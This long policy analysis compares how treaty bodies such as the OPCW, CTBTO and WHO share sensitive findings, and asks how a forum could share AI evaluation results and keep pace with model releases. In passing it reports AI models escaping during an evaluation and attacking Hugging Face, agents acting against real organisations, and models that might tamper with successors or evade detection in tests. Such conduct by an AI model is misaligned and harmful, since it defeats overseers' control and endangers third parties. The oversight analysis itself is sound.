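No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, but it never requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests an inspection must hand over the information behind its suspicions, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. If the Council finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the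 cost. The accuser might also expect a retaliatory request. According to War on the Rocks, the OPCW's members also like to decide by consensus and do not want to seem too coercive.

A student note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018 should have requested a challenge inspection instead. It is unclear whether inspectors could have worked safely in a country at war.

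Governments have been using gentler procedures over Sudan, whose army the United States has accused of using chemical weapons in the civil war. In July 2026 Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). By November some members had requested clarification under Article IX, and the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to investigate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). A state that receives such a request through the Council has 10 days to answer. Sudan has a seat on the Council, which is examining the allegations, but will lose it in May 2027 because members left it out of the next group of African states (Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*). Even while it holds the seat, Sudan could not help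 block a challenge inspection, because the accused state is excluded from that vote.

An AI treaty could adopt the same default, so that a requested test would go ahead unless a large majority objected within hours. But the OPCW's experience suggests that governments may leave such a power unused for decades. The EU's AI Office has also been slow so far to use its power to demand a model.

A universal body can also run out of money. The OPCW's annual budget is €83 million (about $91 million), only a little more than Britain spends on AISI. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The United States may stop much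 of the OPCW's ordinary work by not paying in full, although its one vote on the Council could not have stopped a challenge inspection.

### How test ban data reaches every signatory

The CTBTO looks for nuclear explosions. Its stations record earthquakes, sound waves and radioactive particles, and send their readings to its International Data Centre in Vienna. The CTBTO says more than 30 gigabytes of data a day travel from the stations to the centre and on to member states. The CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* describes a secure website that gives users both the stations' data and the centre's analysis. Each signatory nominates the people who may use it.

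Computers produce the first analysis, and people check and correct it later. The CTBTO supplies the evidence to governments at no charge and leaves each of them to judge whether a state has tested a bomb. It can therefore send data without waiting for governments to agree about an event, and those that disagree can still use the same data.

North Korea's nuclear tests show how quickly this works.

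| Test | What signatories received | When |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2009 | Location, magnitude, depth and time | About 90 minutes after the explosion, with updates within two and four hours |
| 12 February 2013 | Data from the stations | Before North Korea announced the test |
| 9 September 2016 | Data, then a first automatic analysis, then a briefing | Immediately, shortly afterwards, and at 10:30 that morning in Vienna |
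| 3 September 2017 | Data, then a first automatic analysis, then two refinements | Immediately, after about an hour, and within four and six hours |

In 2017 the automatic system used 36 seismic stations to produce a rough first estimate of magnitude 5.8, which analysts later revised to 6.1 (CTBTO, 2017). The CTBTO's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009) describes a technical briefing for signatories on the morning of the 2009 test and a formal meeting the next day. Governments evidently accepted that an early figure might change.

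It takes much longer to prove that an explosion was nuclear than to detect it. Seismic waves can show that something exploded underground, but only radioactive traces confirm a nuclear reaction. The CTBTO (2016) reports that it detected these traces about 55 days after the 2013 test, at stations in Takasaki, Japan, and Ussuriysk, Russia. Certified laboratories can analyse samples from the stations for a fee, and the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires them to send their results to the data centre, where all members can use them.

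The rules are stricter for people outside governments. According to the CTBTO, researchers can get the stations' data only for an approved purpose, and everyone on the project must sign a confidentiality contract. They may publish their conclusions, but they may not publish the raw data or share it with anyone else. These limits seem meant to keep governments in control of a system they pay for, since the readings would be of little use to a bomb-maker.

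All of this happens under a treaty that cannot take effect until 44 named states with significant nuclear capacity have ratified it. Eight of them had not done so by 2017, including the United States and China, according to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, officially still a preparatory commission, can run its stations and share their data, but its members cannot yet demand an inspection of a suspected test site. Governments could likewise begin exchanging AI test results before agreeing on a treaty, though they would have no right to enter a laboratory.

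### Seismic records and evaluation transcripts

The CTBTO can share its seismic readings widely because they contain nothing a government could use to build a weapon. The readings show that an explosion took place, where it was and how large.

By contrast, if an AI model breaks into a test network during an evaluation, the transcript may contain the working attack, the mistakes to avoid and the prompts that got the model to do it. A reader might be able to repeat the attack on a real network or get the same help from another model.

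The Salisbury report was more sensitive than seismic data but less sensitive than a software exploit. The nerve agent's structure would help a skilled chemist more than a seismic reading would help a bomb-maker, which is presumably why the OPCW kept it out of the public summary. But the chemist would still have to work out how to make the agent safely, whereas a software exploit may need no further work.

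Parts of an AI finding resemble a seismic bulletin. AISI's headline results for the Zero Energy test, such as the success rate and median cost, show how serious the capability is without describing the attack. A forum could agree on a short form listing the model, test, score, spending limit and date, and send it to every member as soon as a tester filled it in. The tester could correct it later, as happened with the 2017 magnitude.

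Signatories to the test ban can download the stations' readings and redo the analysis, but members of an AI forum could not check a score without the transcript. The OPCW handled a similar problem in Salisbury by having two laboratories analyse each type of sample. An AI forum could likewise commission two institutes, which could keep their transcripts private and tell members only whether their results agreed, though both could make the same mistake.

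The harder difference is that a nuclear test can be detected from abroad. North Korea could not stop stations in other countries from recording the ground shaking, so the CTBTO needed no permission to learn about its tests. A model that learns to write exploits on a company's own servers produces no such signal. Other governments will learn of the ability only when someone with access tells them, unless the model escapes, as OpenAI's models did in July, or the company publishes the weights.

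## Whether universal membership rules out sharing dangerous findings

The usual argument against bringing AI findings to a universal body starts from the danger of showing a working exploit to 193 governments. It has four steps:

1. A body that any state may join will include rivals, as well as states that protect their own networks poorly.
2. Members may see what the body holds.
3. Dangerous findings would therefore leak.
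4. Developers and governments expect this, so they will withhold their findings.

If the argument holds, a universal body can only discuss what is already public. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a narrower worry, that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the partners in the work.

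### Membership and the right to see a document

Any universal body will include rivals, but a rival with good hackers may be able to get the findings without being a member. *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft chapter by Carnegie and Carson on how international organisations handle sensitive information, describes an interview in which an official at one such organisation admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found the systems useful because they kept out most other states and everyone else.

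The claim that members may see any information the body holds is the weakest part of the argument. The IAEA withholds most inspection data from most of its members, and the OPCW's members saw the full Salisbury report only because Britain agreed to share it.

Carnegie and Carson compare organisations like these to bank vaults. A government typically gives its secret to a few vetted staff, who check it and tell the members what they conclude. The staff may also write a full report for a small group of readers and a redacted one for the rest. Carnegie and Carson report that sensitive information rarely leaked from the organisations they studied. However, part of their evidence comes from interviews with people who work with these systems, who may not know about successful spying, so some leaks may have gone undetected. Carnegie and Carson also think that a small specialised office keeps secrets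 better than a large UN bureaucracy, which is a reason to have a separate unit for AI findings.

A developer might still fear that a majority of members would later vote to open the files. It could reduce that risk by letting the body's staff read the documents on its premises instead of giving them copies, as some states do with sensitive drawings of nuclear plants.

### How the chance of a leak grows

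If each of n recipients leaks a document with probability p, whatever the others do, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the chance of at least one leak when p is 1%.

| Recipients | A body of that size | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Network of safety institutes | 10% |
| 35 | IAEA Board of Governors | 30% |
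| 193 | UN General Assembly | 86% |

The 1% chance of each recipient leaking is an assumption. For sharing with 193 recipients to be as safe as sharing with ten at that rate, each one's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking every month, a group of ten has a 70% chance of at least one leak within a year. That is especially worrying for a pathogen protocol because no patch can make it harmless.

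The simple formula treats all recipients as equally careless and their leaks as unconnected. Changing those assumptions can change the answer a great deal.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 193 states in ten blocs, where each bloc leaks as one with probability 1% | 10% |
| 183 states at 0.1% each and 10 states at 17.5% each | 88% |
| The same 183 states without the other 10 | 17% |
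| A club of nine states at 0.1% each and one at 17.5% | 18% |
| 10 states at 1% each, sharing a website that hackers have a 5% chance of entering | 14% |

Leaks are often connected in practice, because several governments may use the same insecure email software or pass everything to the same ally. If 193 states behaved like ten blocs, the chance of a leak would be no higher than for ten separate recipients. A shared website adds a risk, because one break-in exposes the document regardless of who the recipients are. This added risk matters most for a small group; with 193 separate recipients, the overall risk would stay at about 86%.

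Differences between recipients matter even more. If 183 states are careful and 10 are careless, with the average risk still 1% per state, leaving out the careless ten cuts the overall risk from 88% to 17%. That is slightly below the risk for a ten-member club with one careless member. If all 193 were equally careless, leaving out ten would only cut the risk from 86% to 84%. A forum therefore has more to gain from choosing recipients well than from having few members, but it would need some way to identify which states are careless and would have to be willing to tell them so.

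A forum can also share different parts of a finding with different recipients. If it tells 193 governments what a model can do but gives the exploit to only two companies, the general finding still has an 86% chance of leaking, while the exploit has a 2% chance.

Attackers may also find the exploit without a leak, for example by using an open-weight model a few months later. Suppose they have a 50% chance of doing so before users install the patch. Sharing the exploit with ten recipients raises the overall chance that attackers get it in that time to 55%, and sharing it with 193 raises it to 93%. This is a good reason not to send exploits to every member, but a universal body could adopt that rule as easily as a club could.

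### Why governments withhold findings

Better protection does seem to make governments more willing to share intelligence. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more with the IAEA after the agency strengthened its protection of such material, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers this kind of sharing risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

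Otherwise, states may withhold what they know, and the book chapter gives examples. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not publish them. In the mid-1990s it helped to fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia while withholding intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. It had reason to be cautious, because after American officials publicised their evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal assessment concluded that the disclosures had damaged America's ability to collect intelligence.

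Trade disputes are a closer parallel to AI because the secrets belong to companies. According to the chapter, states disclosed commercially sensitive information more often after the World Trade Organization tightened its confidentiality rules. The WTO's members include the home countries of those companies' competitors.

But governments in these cases had something to gain, such as exposing a rival or winning a dispute. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to withhold information about themselves and their friends, however well an organization protects secrets. Sharing a finding that an American model is dangerous could embarrass an American company and reveal an American advantage to other states, and no confidentiality system would remove those reasons to withhold it.

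Members of a universal body would therefore probably tell it more about foreign models than about their own. This fits what CAISI did in 2026, when it published assessments of Chinese models but foreign governments had to ask for its findings on American ones. Clubs that exclude rivals have the same problem. The White House request in September interrupted access even for Britain, a close ally.

### What happened when companies shared software flaws

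Software companies have shared dangerous technical information across borders for years. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security firms early details of flaws in its products so that they can protect their customers sooner. Microsoft chooses the members, at least a dozen of which are Chinese, and makes them sign a contract that forbids them to take part in attacks.

In September 2021, China changed what those firms might have to tell their government. Under the new rules, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must then share the report with the police ministry and the national computer emergency response centre. The centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service,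 and a known military contractor.

It is less clear how far the duty extends to flaws in other companies' products. Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* lists the two-day deadline among the duties of a product's maker and says the rules only encourage outsiders to report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also describes it as a duty on vendors. Cary and Del Rosso think the duty also covers products that a company uses.

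Enforcement has been broad at least once. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported Log4Shell, a serious flaw in logging software that Alibaba used but did not own. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension remains unclear.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese spies use the reports. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days (flaws still unknown to a product's maker) and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. USCC's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states more firmly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

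In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to breach more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a member of its programme had leaked the flaws. It had accused one Chinese member of a leak in 2012 and suspected at least two others in 2021.

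Several cybersecurity experts suspected a leak this time too, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Hacking Headache* (2025) pointed to another possible route to state hackers, since 12 of 19 companies in the programme were publicly listed as "technical support units" to a Chinese body. Microsoft did not disclose its investigation's findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", so the SharePoint leak is plausible but unproven.

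Microsoft kept its Chinese members but reduced what they received. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) explains that the limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members no longer receive code that demonstrates a flaw. They get a general written description when Microsoft releases the patch. Chinese members used to receive information at least 24 hours before the release.

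The episode is evidence against relying on selective membership. Microsoft had picked its partners and bound them by contract, but a contract is weak protection if the partner's own government can demand the information. The risks from a dozen companies under the same law are also linked, because the same government can make that demand of all of them.

The Chinese rules also restrict outgoing information. Duan and Xie explain that people who look for flaws may not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a new flaw while testing an AI model could report it to the American company that made the software, but probably not to an international forum in Geneva.

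### A graded scheme for one finding

In an invented example, a national institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over a type of remote-control unit used by water companies. The model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, at about $200 each, by exploiting a flaw the manufacturer does not know about. A universal forum could divide the finding as follows, again assuming that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking.

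| Recipients | What they receive | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A warning that AI models can attack some remotely controlled industrial equipment, with advice to take such equipment off the internet where possible | Already public |
| 193 national contact points | The type of equipment, the success rate and cost, the model's release status and the expected date of a patch | 86% |
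| 10 cleared evaluators | The prompts, tools and settings, and the test logs with the exploit removed | 10% |
| The manufacturer and the supplier of the faulty part | The exploit and the technical details needed to repair the flaw | 2% |

The institute and the model's developer already have the full findings, including the exploit, and could leak them, so the risk of the exploit leaking is higher than 2%. Giving the forum's staff a copy would add to that risk, which is a good reason not to give them one.

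The forum should write the severity notice assuming that attackers will read it. Before the patch is out, the notice could name the type of equipment but not the manufacturer. The evaluators need the methods to repeat the test, but the manufacturer needs to know only how the attack works, not which model produced it or how the testers prompted the model. Once most customers have installed the patch, the forum can publish more.

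China's reporting rules leave a gap in the scheme. Cary and Del Rosso read them as applying to any company doing business in China, so a manufacturer that sells its units there might have to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The forum still has to tell the manufacturer, since nobody else can repair the unit. But the forum could find out about such duties beforehand and have the public warning ready.

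Biology fits the scheme less well, because there may be no manufacturer to fix the flaw. If a model can design an order that evades the checks at DNA synthesis companies, those companies need the details. But if it can write a working protocol for a known pathogen, it may be safest not to share the protocol with anyone else.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reported in June that the Five Eyes, the secretive intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. The alliance did not need a universal body to issue such a general warning. A universal body would be more useful for the severity notice, which would reach governments that have no ally with access to the model.

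### Objections to the scheme

Under originator control, the developer or its government could block even a vague warning, which would stop the scheme before it starts. The forum could ask suppliers to agree in advance that they control the methods and the exploit but not a standard public warning. But a supplier that dislikes this condition can send nothing, and outsiders will not know what it has withheld. This problem has no complete solution, and clubs face it too.

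Governments may also resent their unequal status. All of them would belong to the forum, but only ten evaluators would see the methods, and those evaluators would probably come mostly from rich countries. Syria made a similar complaint about the edited Iraqi declaration in 2002. Carnegie and Carson accept that confidentiality systems benefit some states more than others and give well-informed states a subtle form of power.

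The forum could reduce the inequality by publishing its conditions for evaluators and letting laboratories from any country apply. It could also help poorer countries pay for secure premises. One sensible condition would exclude laboratories whose governments can make them hand over details of undisclosed flaws. Although neutrally worded, this condition would probably exclude most Chinese laboratories.

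China could reply that Western testers are also close to intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency helped American officials test OpenAI's o1, and AISI's main cybersecurity partner is part of GCHQ. Cary and Del Rosso contrast China's compulsory reporting with the voluntary American system, which is an important difference. But a government aligned with neither side could still reasonably want every evaluator to promise not to use the forum's material for attacks.

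Most members would also have to trust a verdict they could not check, which Carnegie and Carson call a "leap of faith". Evaluators from rival countries could make the verdict more convincing by signing it together, but the secrecy conditions might exclude one side's evaluators. An institute acceptable to both sides, perhaps Singapore's, could take part instead. Members could check the forum's past cyber warnings more easily than most intelligence, because the forum can release the technical details once customers are safe.

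The warning itself could show attackers where to look. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a company post from November 2026, says an attacker can now turn a known flaw into a working exploit within hours. By Microsoft's figures, 38% of the critical exposures covered by its monthly security updates remain unpatched for more than five days. Even a careful notice about water equipment could lead attackers to the vulnerable kind of device before its owners have repaired it.

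A government that learns of a rival's powerful hacking model might also hurry to build its own. Carnegie and Carson describe a similar risk with nuclear rules in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, arguing that publicising states' violations can weaken the rules, partly by making the danger to other states more obvious.

The forum can reduce these risks by keeping its warnings vague until the patch is ready and by sending the severity notice only shortly before then, so that owners can arrange to have staff available. But a water company cannot do much with a warning that doesn't mention water systems. The forum would have to judge each case, and it would sometimes help an attacker.

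### The cost to states left out

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to defend themselves. When the June directive cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two models, security leaders complained that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Three days after the directive, Poireault (2026) reported the same campaign in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity and argued that past crises had shown they were stronger together.

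Microsoft's limits also cause harm of this kind. Chinese hospitals and small businesses use its software too, and their security firms have lost their head start. Given the suspected leaks, Microsoft had good reason to accept that harm, but the customers had no part in the decision.

A government outside the alliances may learn about a capability only when attackers have it. AISI estimates that open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed ones after about four to seven months. If Ghana's water companies use the equipment in the invented example, they could spend those months replacing it or taking it off the internet. Somebody would have to tell them which type of equipment was at risk, but would not have to share the exploit or the prompts.

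## How fast forums decide compared with how fast models are released

A warning about water equipment would help Ghana only if it came early in those months, while the companies still had time to act. Governments that want to influence a release have less time. From April to November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new top model every nine to twelve weeks. A forum that takes longer than that to reach a view will be judging a model its developer has already replaced.

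### Releases and forum steps

In the table below, a flagship is a model more capable than any its developer had launched before. Each is dated from its first release to anyone outside the company. The dates for Claude models after Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and, for November, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The OpenAI dates match those on endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, except for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vetted partners got that model 13 days before the public rollout on 9 July, the date in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) confirms the last OpenAI date in the table.

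| 2026 | Flagship releases | Selected other models | Steps by forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Not listed | Not listed | Safety institutes' joint tests (November 2024, February and July 2025); UN resolution on the Panel (26 August 2025); Panel's first meeting (3 March) |
| April | Mythos Preview (7), GPT-5.5 (23) | Opus 4.7 (16) | – |
| May | – | Opus 4.8 (28) | EU officials due to meet Anthropic about Mythos (28) |
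| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9), GPT-5.6 Sol (26) | Sonnet 5 (30) | News of Anthropic's offer to ENISA (1); G7 leaders discuss access (mid-June) |
| July | – | Opus 5 (24) | Panel's preliminary report (1); UN Global Dialogue (6–7); safety institutes' testing guide |
| August | – | GPT-5.6 Cyber (7) | EU powers take effect (2); first EU requests for information (24) |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1), GPT-6 Astra (3) | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Commission confirms ENISA has Mythos 5 (10); Panel's first brief (21); Canada proposes a board to the G7 (22) |
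| October | – | Haiku 5.5 (7), GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | – |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9), GPT-6.2 Astra (17) | GPT-6 Cyber (5), GPT-6.2 Sol (17) | EU sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions |
| December | – | – | Canada still pressing for its board (3) |
| 2027 | – | – | Panel's full report |

The next table gives the length of the main intervals and the number of flagships launched during each. It includes the June shutdown for comparison.

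| Interval | Days | Flagship releases |
|---|---|---|
| UN: resolution to the Panel's first meeting | 189 | At least 4 |
| UN: first meeting to preliminary report | 120 | 5, including GPT-5.4 on 5 March |
| UN: preliminary report to full report | At least 184 | 4 by 5 December |
| EU: Mythos Preview's announcement to confirmed access to Mythos 5 | 156 | 5 |
| EU: first information requests to 5 December, with no formal proceedings announced | 103 | 4 |
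| Safety institutes: last published joint test to 5 December | At least 492 | 8 since April alone |
| G7: Canada's proposal to 5 December, with no board agreed | 74 | 2 |
| United States: launch of Fable 5 to the order against foreign access | 3 | 0 |

The EU's effort to get access to Mythos took almost twice as long as the longest gap between one company's flagship models. Anthropic's choices, American controls and unfinished access terms all prolonged it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 nine days before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5.

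These counts understate the pace because they don't show how quickly abilities become cheaper. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, performs as well on most work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that the model, launched 26 days after GPT-6 Astra, nearly matches Astra on several kinds of work at a fifth of the price. A forum that studied only flagship models could miss when an ability became cheap.

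But a forum does not have to start again with every flagship model. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it placed at that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A forum that tracked dangerous abilities instead of product launches might have treated Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra as the year's two turning points in hacking. They were 149 days apart, a more manageable pace.

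### Four kinds of speed

People who call international bodies slow may mean that they are slow to give a warning, complete a test, reach a decision or create an institution. How long each takes differs greatly, even within one body.

Creating an institution is usually the slowest step, but governments only have to do it once. The UN's advisory body began work in October 2023, and the Panel it recommended first met almost two and a half years later. The Panel then produced a report in 120 days and its September brief in even less time. By comparison, Oweke notes, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years for each assessment cycle and its biodiversity panel takes three. Unlike those panels, the AI Panel does not have to wait for governments to review its drafts and approve its summaries. Its short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, which makes them faster but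 somewhat less reliable.

A warning can go out as soon as someone with the authority to send it has some evidence, and waiting for certainty may defeat its purpose. When it released the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) said that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". The test ban organisation doesn't wait for certainty and sends out early readings that it may later correct.

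AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already built its hardest network. Other forums can also test models quickly by building their tests before they know which models they will get.

The fastest decision of the year came from a single government, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 three days after launch. The EU sent its first requests for information 22 days after its powers took effect. By early December, however, it had not opened formal proceedings over incidents that came to light in July. The EU's procedure gives developers a chance to respond, which Anthropic did not get from the Commerce Department in June.

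### How long testers get

Outside testers usually have between a few days and a few weeks to test a model before its launch. The table draws mainly on miclchen's compilation of published testing times, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Outside evaluators | About a week |
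| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | AISI | 4 days |

The times get shorter towards the bottom, but the testers did different work, so this is weak evidence of a trend. All the times are well below the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

The time between the first results and the launch matters more to governments. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. It had preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November, five days before OpenAI launched the model. Even a forum that received METR's results immediately would have had less than a week to read them, consult its members and ask OpenAI to wait.

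Testers say that more testing time would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to tamper with its successor. Other risks depend on whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does, which a tester cannot learn by testing the finished model.

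In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less in tests, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) says that problems that appear only over long tasks, or when many agents work together, also take longer to find.

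A short test can still show that a model is dangerous, as AISI's did, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A forum with only a few days to test should therefore be readier to issue a warning than a reassurance.

### The World Health Organization's 24-hour rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) has more than 190 member states, and its International Health Regulations give a national authority 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent outbreak. The authority asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel and trade. If the answer to at least two of these is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, the country must report even a single case.

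WHO can also act on unofficial reports. It asks the country concerned to verify them and should get a first reply within 24 hours. If the country will not cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments. After hearing from a committee of experts, the director-general decides whether the event is an international emergency, and the members do not vote.

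In 2009, WHO's director-general declared an emergency seven days after the United States reported cases of a new H1N1 influenza on 18 April. WHO was much slower with Ebola in West Africa. It announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, when the disease had reached several countries. In the later Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the declaration came 350 days after the first report, at the emergency committee's fourth meeting.

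Both stages were late for COVID-19. WHO's office in China found a notice from Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December 2019, and WHO asked China for verification the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit, and WHO alerted all its members on 5 January. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, so WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel also criticised governments that did little in February, after the declaration.

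WHO told its members about the Ebola and COVID-19 outbreaks long before it declared them emergencies. No other member had to approve the warnings, so WHO's large membership did not hold them up. The delays came from a government that was slow to share what it knew and from officials who hesitated over a decision with large economic costs. A smaller group of governments could have both problems. Canada's G7 proposal involves far fewer governments than WHO and has produced no warning system.

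An AI rule could use similar questions, such as whether the ability is new, whether an unskilled user could exploit it, whether the affected systems are in several countries and whether the public will soon have the model. If two of the answers were yes, a government would have to send the forum a short severity notice within 24 hours. Under this rule, Britain would have had to tell other governments by about 29 July that AISI's agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI made the incident public in August.

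The rule would have helped less with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had drafted its announcement by March, but a government can report only what it knows, so developers would need a similar duty to report to their own governments. The United States would also have to join, and WHO has no penalty for a member that fails to report.

### Ways to speed up a forum

#### Delegated powers

WHO's experts were divided over mpox in July 2022, and the director-general declared an emergency anyway. An AI forum could likewise let its director issue a warning alone and let a small council ask institutes for tests. With that authority, the Panel's co-chairs could have issued a UN warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026, up to 85 days before the preliminary report. Governments could already read Anthropic's announcement, so the main benefit would have been practical advice for those without their own experts.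 The co-chairs still could not have tested the model. How well delegation works also depends on who holds the power, as WHO's wait over Ebola in 2014 showed. A director who relies on a few large donors might hesitate to embarrass one of them.

#### Thresholds agreed in advance

A threshold saves time because people argue about what to do before they know whose model is involved. OpenAI has used one internally. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the Critical level, according to Axios. OpenAI says it also isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and required an alignment evaluation before internal use.

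A forum could set its own steps to follow when a model crosses a common threshold. These might include a severity notice within 24 hours and a test by two named institutes. If the threshold had been completing AISI's 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview would have crossed it in April. Members would then have known what to ask for, and the EU might have spent less time working out its request.

A threshold can miss a risky model that falls just short of it. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in two browsers and the building blocks of an attack, but not a complete working exploit. OpenAI still released it in phases, because the company thought benchmark thresholds could not capture every way of using a model. The model was later involved in AISI's July incident. A forum would therefore need to let its staff act on models below the threshold when they had good reason.

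#### Standing access agreements

A forum that negotiates access to each model separately may still be negotiating when the next one is released. If ENISA had signed an agreement and set up a secure system by April, and Anthropic had honoured the agreement, the agency could have worked with Mythos Preview for up to 66 days before the June export directive. It might have kept access afterwards, as some early members of Project Glasswing did. Of the four remedies, arranging access in advance would probably have saved the EU the most time.

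It would not have been enough on its own. AISI had working arrangements with both companies in September and still lost access. An agreement for American models would have to include the American government, which would ideally issue an export licence in advance and promise to give notice before any suspension. The government could break that promise, but it would have to do so openly.

#### Developers' delays

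Developers can also slow their own work. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

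A six-week pause before training is longer than any testing time in the table above, but testers have no model to examine during it. A similar delay could have moved Mythos Preview's announcement from 7 April to 19 May. The talks over access would then have started six weeks later, unless Anthropic had told the EU about the model in the meantime.

Annawang proposes a delay that testers could use, in which a developer would file the hash of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. Annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would give developers a reason to set aside fewer versions for testing.

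A ten-day wait would have been long enough for a test like the one AISI ran in November. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, and the proposal allows evaluations from the first day. The forum would also need access to the model during the wait. The EU could not test GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI ran its extra tests, because ENISA received the model only after its launch.
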